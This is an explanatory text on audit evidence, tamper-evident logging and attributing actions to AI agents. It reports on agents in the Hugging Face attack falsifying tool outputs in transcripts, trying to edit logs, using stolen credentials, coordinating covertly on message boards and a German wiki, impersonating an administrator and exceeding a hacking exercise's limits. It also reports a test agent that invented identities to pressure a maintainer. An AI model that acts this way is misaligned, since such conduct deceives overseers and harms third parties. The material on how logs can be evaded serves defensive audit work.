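The auditor's opinion describes the controls at year-end, so a company that fixes its reviews in September may still pass in December if the new procedure has run long enough for the auditor to test it. This encourages prompt repairs, which seems sensible, but it also means a company can get a clean opinion on its controls even if nobody read the logs for the first eight months of the year.

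### Finding out whether anyone used the access

Suppose that until September nine people at the wholesaler knew the password of one super-user ID, and nobody reviewed its sessions. Harms can still look for signs that somebody used the access. He could extract everything the ID did in those months and ask for a ticket or document behind each change. He could also compare the current supplier bank accounts and security settings with a backup from January, and ask who made each change and why.

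If the auditor finds nothing, the control has still failed. Under AS 2201, an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements. The search is still useful for the audit of the accounts themselves, where the auditor must decide how much additional testing the failure makes necessary. A clean result would offer some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because a super-user who misused the ID may also have been able to alter the logs.

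This makes evidence from outside the company more valuable. Harms can ask suppliers to confirm directly what the wholesaler owes them, and get statements from the bank. If the company gives him the bank's statements as electronic files, the amended AS 1105 requires him to understand how the company received and processed them. He must also test either whether the company modified the files or its controls over them, and because nine people share a super-user password, he should test the files.

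He has to examine journal entries in any case. AS 2401 requires this even when the controls over them work, because managers can override controls by manipulating the records themselves or by telling employees to do it. The auditor learns how entries normally come about, asks the people involved about unusual activity, selects entries and checks the documents behind them. The standard lists common traits of fraudulent entries:

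- They go to unrelated or seldom-used accounts.
- The person who posts them doesn't usually post entries.
- They come at the end of the period with little or no explanation.
- They have no account numbers.
- They contain round numbers or a consistent final digit.

The entries of 30 September fit several items on the list. But the list is public, and a careful fraudster will post an unrounded amount in the middle of the month with a convincing description. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to focus on entries made at period-end but also to consider testing entries from the rest of the year.

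Comparing the entries with the change in the account's balance shows whether the list is complete. Suppose the machinery account opened the year at 3.1 million euros and closed it at 4.6 million, but the entries Harms received add up to an increase of only 0.9 million. His list doesn't account for 0.6 million of the increase. Someone may have filtered the export badly or left out the entries he most needed to see. The comparison could also expose a super-user who changed a balance directly in the database without posting an entry.

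Auditors often neglect this work. In January 2025, staff at the PCAOB, the audit regulator, published an *Audit Focus* on journal entries for auditors of smaller public companies. *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (Auditor Liability Bulletin, 2025) lists common deficiencies the staff had found. Some auditors hadn't tested whether the population of entries was complete. Others had set criteria for suspicious entries and then tested none of the entries that met them. Bramwell reports in *PCAOB Puts Spotlight on Journal Entries in Latest ‘Audit Focus’* that the staff still finds a large number of such deficiencies.

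These findings are about journal entries rather than reviews of super-user sessions, and they don't show what share of audits fail. But an auditor who accepts a list of entries without checking that it is complete probably wouldn't check a list of 212 sessions either.

### When an AI agent posts the entries or reads the logs

AS 2201, which the PCAOB adopted in 2007, has rules for controls that people perform and for automated controls, but none specifically for AI agents. If the wholesaler replaces Voss with an agent that reads the session logs, Harms has to decide which rules fit.

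The rules for automated controls are more lenient. The PCAOB generally expects these controls to carry less risk if the general IT controls work, since fully automated controls aren't usually prone to human failure. That reasoning suits a program that behaves the same way until somebody changes it. But an agent may judge the same log differently on two runs, and its provider may replace the underlying model mid-year. Harms would be safer treating the agent like a human reviewer, whose competence he has to establish and whose work he has to repeat across the whole period.

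The auditor could give the agent Brandt's log a hundred times and count how often it flags the changed bank account. This wouldn't work with Voss, who would recognise the log on the second attempt. The auditor could then repeat the test with logs in which the fraud is harder to see.

An agent that posts journal entries makes several of the warning signs in AS 2401 less useful. It may post thousands of entries under one account and explain each one fluently, so neither an unusual name nor a blank description will stand out. A finance director who wants a false entry may also only need to instruct the agent, whereas an accountant might refuse or later tell the auditor. Her instruction should be in the transcript, though, so Harms should ask the company to keep the transcripts and should treat them as part of the support for each entry he tests.

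## What the record contains and whether it can be trusted

Harms can use an agent's transcript to support a journal entry only if the transcript is complete and unaltered. This is harder to establish for an agent than for an administrator like Brandt, because the accounting system recorded Brandt's actions independently, while some agents can access the software that records theirs.

### Six places where an agent leaves traces

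In the first section, an agent entered new bank details for supplier 4471 after reading an email. That one change can leave entries in six places:

| Layer | What it shows | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The email, the model's reasoning, the tool call it wrote and the output it received | Anything outside the model's view | The company running the agent, and the agent itself if it can reach the recording software |
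| Tool gateway, a program that passes the agent's calls on to its tools | The call as the accounting system received it, and the reply | Actions that bypass the gateway | The gateway's administrators |
| Identity provider, the service that issues credentials | Which account got access to which system, and when | What the account did with the access | Security administrators |
| Operating system | Programs that ran and files that changed on the agent's machine | Events on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, including an agent that has gained them |
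| Network | Which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted connections | Network administrators |
| Target system, here the accounting software | The old and new account numbers | The email, and the agent's reasons | The target's own super-users, such as Keller |

The reviewer needs several of these layers. The transcript, for example, records the tool call only as the model wrote it. If the accounting system's change log shows a different account number, something between the model and the accounting system changed it, and she should look at the gateway's log next.

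A company should keep at least one record that neither the agent nor its usual administrators can write to, because a second record adds little if the same person can edit both. For example, it can copy every entry immediately to a server that another team runs.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why it matters where a log is kept. OpenAI's agents worked in containers, closed-off environments that held local logs of their activity. Wijk and colleagues found that several agents realised they could edit or delete these logs, but correctly concluded that the logs were not the authoritative copy. The investigators read transcripts that OpenAI kept outside the containers.

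The agents' message board was less well protected because it sat on the package server they all shared. According to OpenAI, agents had administrator rights on the cluster running that server by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. They found attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and agents had little reason to try. But the researchers had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not rule out material changes.

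Hugging Face reports that it cut off access to its infrastructure on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access then. This agreement is stronger evidence than two matching OpenAI logs would be, because the agents would have had to alter records at both companies to fake it.

### The fields a record needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and work back to the evidence. They write the verdict as

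V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under review, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule, r is the responsible person or component (or the whole chain of them), and σ is the protection of the record against later changes. If the record can't supply any one of these, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

The record of an action needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Suppose an agent calls the accounting system 40 times, and the log lists the time and function name of every call but omits the account used, the data sent and the reply. Nian and colleagues would give this log a perfect score for coverage, because no action is missing. They measure fidelity separately, as the share of necessary fields that are preserved, and this log would score two out of five. A reviewer would know that the agent had called "change supplier"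 40 times but not which suppliers it had changed.

The context includes failed attempts, approvals, and handoffs to other agents. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent a harmless message or got around the check. A log without an approval is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. The paper suggests explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but treats the problem as unsolved.

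Whether an auditor can check a rule depends on the fields that the company chose to record. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule π needs a field that is absent from every relevant entry in the log L, then π(L) = ⊥, which means that an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if a company requires approval before any change to bank details but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. They concede that the result isn't deep, but in practice it means that a company should write its rules before it designs its log.

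The slot for responsibility requires identity fields, which the next section covers. For the last slot, the paper ranks protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links the entries by hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures (both explained below). Only two of the existing approaches the paper surveys offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Delay is probably not the main obstacle to adding it. In the paper's own test, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

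### A draft standard for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents. It was published in March through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and revised in August. It is a draft by one author, from a company called CyberSecAI, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress.

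The August version has 12 mandatory fields, one more than the March version. They cover some of a reviewer's needs better than others:

| What a reviewer needs | What the August draft provides |
|---|---|
| Time and order | Mandatory time, link to the previous entry, and a new field stating whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| Which agent acted | Mandatory agent ID, software version and session ID; the name of the language model is optional |
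| On whose behalf | No mandatory field |
| What the agent did | Mandatory type of action and details, with hashes in place of the data itself |
| How it ended | Mandatory: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| Human involvement | Optional field for a person who intervened |
| Why the system refused an action | Optional list of reasons |
| Protection against changes | Mandatory hash of the previous entry; optional signature |

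A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. Sharif uses hashes to keep personal data out of the log. For supplier 4471, the reviewer would find 64 characters computed from the details the agent had entered. She could not work out the new account number from them, but if she had a copy of the details from elsewhere, she could confirm that it matched. If nobody kept a copy, the entry would have very low fidelity in Nian's sense.

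*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that protects privacy by encrypting the full content of each log entry with its own key and storing it separately. A company can then give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

Their record has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the checks on it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the information the agent had drawn on, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. They record the proposed action and what ran separately because a command can change before it is executed. They leave out the chain of thought, partly because its form differs between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Omitting it is reasonable when the aim is to establish what an agent did, but without it Wijk and colleagues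 would have lost much of their evidence about why the agents acted.

The August version of Sharif's draft adds a field for when the recorder wrote an entry relative to the action. A log written after an action can't show that anyone checked the action beforehand, so for high-risk systems the draft requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database record. But the recorder fills in the field itself, and it could write "pre_execution" an hour after the action. The draft forbids this and offers an optional timestamp from an outside authority that would help to expose it. Without that timestamp, the field is only the recorder's claim about when it wrote the entry.

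### What EU law requires

Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) and correctly quotes the article's first paragraph, which requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. But in the draft, Sharif wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. That phrase comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and legislators removed it from the adopted article.

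Article 12(2) as adopted requires the logs to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to let the organisations using it oversee its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or signatures. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, but it can choose another method.

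Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or have it developed and market it under their name, to keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

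Sharif's timeline is also out of date. Both versions of the draft give 2 August 2026 as the date the Act becomes fully applicable, but the EU had postponed the high-risk duties by the time the second version appeared on 19 August. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

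These duties will never apply to many agents with super-user rights. Annex III doesn't list ordinary bookkeeping, so the agent that changed supplier 4471 is probably not a high-risk system, however much money it can redirect. The company would then keep a good log only for its own reasons or because its auditor asks for one.

### How to make later changes visible

A tamper-evident log doesn't stop anyone from changing an entry, but it lets a reviewer detect the change. The simplest method is a hash chain, in which the recorder computes

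h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)

where m_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value h_0.

Suppose the agent's log has three entries: it read the email (m_1), changed the account number to one ending 8027 (m_2), and marked the email as done (m_3). If someone later edits m_2 so that the number ends 3310, the stored h_2 no longer matches the entry. Recomputing h_2 also changes h_3, which depends on it. Deleting m_2 or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

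A person who can edit the entries can usually edit the hashes too. An administrator could change m_2, recompute h_2 and h_3, and leave a consistent chain. The method works only if someone outside his control already has the original h_3. The company could, for example, send the latest hash to its auditor every evening. Nian and colleagues rank hash-chained logs above append-only ones, which seems too high for a chain that one administrator can rewrite from start to finish.

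Sharif's draft uses the same idea in a slightly different form, which Sharif writes as

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

Each record contains a SHA-256 hash of the previous record, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. JCS puts the previous record into one fixed text form before hashing. No later record contains the last record's hash, so nothing protects the last record unless the agent has signed it. Someone could also cut off the end of a session without breaking the chain. The draft recommends a closing record but doesn't require one, so if a session lacks one, it may have crashed or someone may have deleted its ending. Signatures don't fully solve the problem either, because the agent signs with its own key and can validly sign a false entry.

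Checking a chain also takes a lot of work when the log is long. A Merkle tree is quicker to check. The recorder hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries takes 20 rounds of pairing.

To prove that entry 700,000 belongs to this log, the company gives the auditor the entry and 20 hashes. The first is the hash of the neighbouring entry, the second is the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. He combines the entry's hash with these in order and checks that the result matches the root he already holds. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes and don't reveal the contents of any other entry. With a plain chain, he would have to recompute roughly 350,000 links to get from that entry to the latest hash.

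Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built logs on trees of this kind. Their design also gives the auditor a short proof that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. He can use it to detect whether a company has changed earlier entries since he received the last root.

Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, dealt with an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log. In a simple version of their idea, the recorder gives each entry a tag that only somebody with the current secret key can compute:

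t_i = MAC(k_i, m_i), then k_(i+1) = H(k_i)

The recorder computes each new key by hashing the old one, which it then erases. An auditor keeps a copy of the first key somewhere else, so he can compute all the later ones and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only k_501. He can't run the hash function backwards to get k_500, so he can't forge the first 500 entries, but he can write whatever he likes from entry 501 onwards. This protection of earlier entries is called forward integrity. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) combines changing keys with a hash chain for logs on machines that their owners can't fully trust.

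Bindschaedler and colleagues protect agents' logs with a hash chain and Merkle trees, and publish the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Publishing a root after every 100 entries costs $2.30 for 100,000 entries. They recommend this mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party, and consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms. This is unsurprising, because the mathematics practically guarantees it if the program has no bugs.

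They also adopt Schneier and Kelsey's limit that once an intruder controls the machine, nothing guarantees that new entries are true. This limit is more serious for agents. An intruder may have arrived after most of the log was written, but an agent that writes its own log could have falsified it from the first entry, so forward integrity doesn't protect the log from the agent.

### Entries that were false when written

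All these methods show that an entry has not changed since the recorder wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If an agent feeds a false output to the recorder, a hash chain will preserve it.

In the Hugging Face case, roughly 7% of transcripts (at least 96 of about 1,300) contained falsified tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows a different word as the output. Even if OpenAI had put every line of that transcript into a hash chain and published the root, the wrong output would have passed every check.

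The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to recognise, but the count of 96 is a minimum. They searched the transcripts with a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and know of several cases it missed, including falsifications by the agent that founded the message board. They think the model missed these mostly because the falsifications were complex and took place partly in background processes. Gaps in the transcripts may have hidden others.

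An agent might have hidden something larger than the tests the investigators found. They argue that there is a wide gap between those tests and tampering that leaves no trace, and that they would expect to see some cases in between if agents had attempted it. The argument is fair, but it is weaker because the search missed known cases. To estimate how many it missed, somebody would have to check a random sample of the remaining 1,200 or so transcripts with a more reliable method. Even a small sample would take a lot of work, because the transcripts are often many millions of tokens (pieces of words) long.

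Keeping a second record is a better safeguard than reading the first more closely. If a recorder outside the agent's container had logged what actually ran, a program could have compared each command with the one in the transcript. Bindschaedler's separate fields for the proposed and the executed action allow this comparison, but only if the two fields come from different sources. Otherwise, an agent that can falsify one could falsify both.

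### Testing whether the record is complete

A record can also mislead by leaving things out. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude this problem from their design, which protects the entries the system receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives all of them. Harms found two missing sessions by comparing the list of checkouts with the accounting system's list of logons. The same method works for agents if two sources record the same events.

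Wijk and colleagues had two such sources, the copy of the message board and the agents' transcripts. Each message on the board must have come from some action, so complete transcripts should contain a matching tool call for each one. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, leaving out shared files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.

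It found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the agent that had probably written the message, or the script behind it, but not the action itself, often because the transcript had ended too early or a container reset had erased part of it. The rows of their results table add up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

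A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. With 93 matches, the true share probably lies between about 86% and 97% (95% confidence interval). With an identified author for 99 messages, the range is about 94.5% to nearly 100%. The second estimate fits the sample well, but "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. A separate calculation put the activity lost to container resets at 3% to 4%, which supports the general picture. The investigators would have needed about 400 messages to halve the width of these ranges.

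An earlier round of the test had a much worse result, which changed the investigation. OpenAI had by then supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches.

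The investigators had therefore been working with less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by a simple search for the message board's address. This set partly overlapped with the first, and the investigators learned of the successful falsifications only after they received it. An investigator who gets a selection of logs from the company under review should therefore run a test like this before drawing conclusions.

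The test also can't detect an agent that never wrote to the board, or a message that somebody deleted before OpenAI copied it. Agents communicated through other channels too, although OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of their unauthorised messages on the package server. Checking the board for each message in the transcripts would help to find deleted messages, but not agents absent from both records.

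### When nobody records the warnings

At Anthropic, a single setting removed a whole category of log entries. The company runs classifiers, programs meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the company's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, reports that these classifiers didn't work on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, while the classifiers weren't working, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

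The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. According to the report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A reviewer who looked for warnings from these platforms would have found none, whether or not contractors had misbehaved. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, also describes an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

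Anthropic could check the period afterwards because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message a person had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Employees read the remaining 62 and another 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

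That is reassuring, but it depends on how well Claude chose the 1,197. If Claude missed a dangerous conversation, no employee would have read it, and The Next Web does not mention anyone checking a random sample of the transcripts Claude did not select. The check also depended on how long Anthropic had kept its data. A company that deleted transcripts after six months, the EU's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, could have examined only a little more than half of the period.

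Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. That leaves some use unmonitored, and the company could measure how much by comparing the number of agent runs on its computing bills with the number in its monitoring system.

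A company can detect a recorder that isn't logging anything more directly by testing it. Every day, it could use each platform to send a harmless request that the classifier should flag, and alert someone if no entry appears in the log. On the contractor platforms, this test would have failed on the first day. The company should also use separate settings for blocking and recording, so that an employee with a good reason to turn off blocking doesn't unknowingly turn off recording too.

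## Identifying who acted

A log entry usually gives the name of an account. To get from there to whoever is responsible, a reviewer has to find the session in which someone used the account, then the person or agent behind that session, and, if it was an agent, whoever set the agent going. She needs different evidence for each step:

| Step | Usual evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| From log entry to account | The account name in the entry | A program does the work of many users under one name, so the database log shows only the program |
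| From account to session | Logon and checkout records | Several people are logged on at once, or a thief has the password |
| From session to person or agent | A personal login, a session recording, the ID of an agent run | The person lent the login to a colleague or gave it to an agent |
| From agent to whoever set it going | The agent's instructions, or a token that names the person it acts for | The agent followed an email or another agent |

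### Shared accounts and service accounts

A checkout procedure like SAP's ties a shared account such as ADMIN_02 to one person at a time. Companies without such a procedure can send all administrators through a gateway server, where each logs on under her own name and the server records the session as video or keystrokes. If two administrators are using ADMIN_02 at the same time and one changes a supplier's bank details, the recordings show which session made the change, and the gateway's logon record gives the administrator's name.

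A screen recording doesn't show who was at the keyboard. It is simpler to give each administrator her own privileged account and a hardware key that she has to plug in. This also gives stronger evidence of who acted, because an intruder needs the key as well as the password. An administrator can still lend her key and password to a colleague, but the reviewer can then at least start by asking her who borrowed them.

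A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Nobody checks it out, and it may stay logged on for months. Suppose the wholesaler's account SVC_FIN serves the nightly payment job, the supplier portal and an AI agent, and its password is stored in a file that three administrators can read. An entry under SVC_FIN could then come from any of three programs or three people. If each program had its own account, the reviewer would know which one to look at. Better still, the company can issue each agent run a new credential that expires when the run ends. The agent then has no long-lived password to steal, and the reviewer can trace each of its log entries to a single run.

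When someone acts with stolen credentials, the logs point to the credentials' owner, who wasn't involved. On 10 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, an agent that called itself 38148c found two working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the agents' message board. OpenAI later identified other third parties whose exposed credentials agents had used to further the attack. A reviewer who checked only the account name would have blamed the owners of those credentials. In a separate case, OpenAI reports that a model under test at the security firm Irregular found credentials for an outside website and used them to operate the site.

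One actor can also look like several. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A reviewer who treated each account as a separate person would have missed that one agent controlled them all.

### An agent with a person's login

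An agent may also use a person's login with her consent. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, an article from the login software company Auth0, describes how this works. The user connects the agent to another system once, and the agent's software stores the resulting token, a piece of data that a program presents in place of a password. The agent can use the token hours or weeks later, and the other system's log will make it look as though the user did the work.

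Suppose Lindner, who manages purchasing at the wholesaler, connects an agent to the accounting system so that it can keep supplier records up to date. One night this line appears in the log:

`02:14:09 user=lindner action=change_supplier supplier=5120 field=bank_account`

Lindner was asleep at the time, which suggests that the agent made the change. If the agent had made it at eleven in the morning, the log entry would have looked exactly like her own work. The network address may help, because an agent often runs on a different machine from its user. This only works if the accounting system records addresses and the agent isn't running on her laptop.

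Auth0 recommends keeping such tokens in a central store that records each retrieval. If the store shows that an agent fetched Lindner's token at 02:13, that agent probably made the change at 02:14. It is harder to tell who acted if she has two agents and both fetched the token. Auth0 also suggests giving each run an ID and passing it to every system involved, so that nobody has to match entries by time. The company sells such a store, but concedes that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

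### Tokens that name both parties

A better log line would name both Lindner and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, defines a token that makes this possible. OAuth is a widely used method by which people let one program into another without giving it their password. In Lindner's case the exchange would work like this:

1. Lindner logs in to the company's identity provider, which issues a token that names her as the subject, the person on whose behalf the agent will act.
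2. The agent logs in with its own credential and gets a token that names it, "supplier-agent".
3. The agent sends both tokens to the identity provider and asks for a new one for the accounting system.
4. The identity provider checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Lindner. If so, it signs a new token that expires after, say, ten minutes.
5. The agent presents the new token to the accounting system, which checks the signature and copies both names into its log.

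The part of the new token that matters to a reviewer is short (`sub` stands for subject and `act` for actor):

`{"sub": "lindner", "act": {"sub": "supplier-agent"}}`

The log line would now read:

`02:14:09 user=lindner actor=supplier-agent run=7f21 action=change_supplier supplier=5120 field=bank_account`

The standard doesn't require the run number, which the company added itself, or the agent's token from step 2. Without that token, the identity provider can issue one that names only Lindner, which the standard calls impersonation, and the log line still won't show whether Lindner or the agent acted. So a company that uses token exchange may still be unable to tell its staff from their agents. The reviewer should inspect an actual token and check whether the accounting system has a field for the actor.

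Agents also pass work to other agents. If supplier-agent asks a second agent, ledger-agent, to make the change, another exchange produces a nested token:

`{"sub": "lindner", "act": {"sub": "ledger-agent", "act": {"sub": "supplier-agent"}}}`

The outermost actor is the one making the current request, and each deeper level is one step earlier. Here ledger-agent is acting for Lindner, and the work came to it through supplier-agent. Under the standard, systems must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so their names are only informational. If supplier-agent passes on its own token instead of exchanging it for a new one, ledger-agent can use that token, and the log will show the wrong agent. The company can reduce this risk by tying each token to a secret key that only the right agent holds.

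South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose agent-specific credentials. The user's ordinary identity token stays, and a second token identifies and describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and records what the user has allowed this agent to do. A reviewer could then compare the log with the limits Lindner set, which would help her more than the two names alone.

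A valid token shows that the identity provider let supplier-agent act for Lindner and that whoever made the request had the token, but not that Lindner wanted a new bank account for supplier 5120. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the path by which authority reached an agent from the path by which information reached it. The token covers only authority, so if the agent changed the account because of instructions in a fraudster's email, the token and the log line would be the same as for an honest request.

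Surapani and colleagues also count the operator, the organisation that configures an agent and supplies its credentials, among the parties whose authority matters. Lindner's token doesn't show who wrote the agent's standing instructions. Somebody at the wholesaler will remember, but if the company rents the agent from a software firm, it needs a record of which instructions were in force that night.

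The company could require Lindner to approve every change of bank details on her phone. Auth0 recommends such approvals for actions like sending money or deleting files, and they leave a record of who agreed and when. But suppose the phone showed only "Update supplier 5120?" and she tapped "Approve" within two seconds, for the nineteenth time that evening. Like Voss's signatures on the session logs, her approval would prove only that she clicked. The record would be more useful if the phone had displayed the old and new account numbers and the log had kept the text she saw. A reviewer would still have to decide whether she was entitled to approve the change.

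### Many copies of one model

The name "supplier-agent" may not identify a single actor, because the company could have forty copies running at once. The run number in the log line identifies which copy acted if the company's software assigns that number. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such numbers on their message board. They posted each message by creating a directory on the package server and including the sender's name, which they chose themselves, in the directory name.

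The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task arrived and picked a different name beginning with PHASEONE to distinguish itself from the founder. OpenAI redacted the rest of that name, so Wijk and colleagues write it as PHASEONE[big]. The newcomer had much more of its budget left than the founder, which sent it a file of findings and handed over its projects.

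The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was a name, usually that of the successor. PHASEONE[big] was one of the main organisers. The investigators estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that went back to it. Because the sample is so small, the true share of agents could be anywhere between roughly 15% and 50%. Still, anyone who reads the name as a project phase will miss that hundreds of assignments came from one agent.

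The investigators matched messages to runs by finding the tool calls that had written them. OpenAI had sorted the transcripts by model, and its search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 runs of the unreleased research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

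Wijk and colleagues conclude that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model and about 5% of Sol, though they can't rule out a small contribution from other models. Sol accounted for about 10% of the runs that used the board, so if both figures are right, its copies joined the attack less often than the other runs did.

Finding out who had prompted an agent to act was harder. The investigators think 38148c looked for credentials on the orders of an agent called MARB051, because 38148c wrote in its chain of thought that it had to report to "MARB". They trace the search to PHASEONE10841, which had posted about a restricted dataset on Hugging Face a day earlier. PHASEONE10841 was working on a hacking exercise from OpenAI, and its instructions were to use only one specified vulnerability. The trail therefore ends with researchers who had started the run but had not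 asked for a search for credentials.

Delegation tokens would not have recorded this chain, because they record grants of authority and MARB051 had none to grant. It could only make a request, which 38148c followed, so a reviewer has to piece the chain together from messages and transcripts. A company can make that easier by having the software that starts each run assign it an ID, and having a gateway outside the agent's control attach that ID to every request. Reviewers can then trace each request to a run without relying on the names agents give themselves.

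### Attribution from public traces

People outside the company that runs an agent have no run IDs or transcripts, so they have to work from what the agent left on websites. Four researchers did this in the case of DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says they asked a language model what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write to, then searched those sites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they used the wiki's edit history to rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted.

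ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and now had nearly 17,000 new ones. This volume made it easy to see that the writers were agents, but establishing who operated them was harder.

The account names suggested a link to OpenAI but didn't prove one, because anyone can choose such a name. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The agents also opened an account with almost the same user name as one of the wiki's administrators and posed as that person, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. A press report, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, puts the number of different names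 at 3,700, but this isn't a count of the agents, because one agent can use several names.

About 98.5% of the edits came from network addresses of Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Azure has many other customers, so a prankster could have rented a machine there and called himself OpenAIResearcher. A network address also identifies whoever owns or rents a machine, and someone else may be using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through a machine they had broken into, which a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal. Tracing its address would have led to Modal and then to that customer, who was also a victim.

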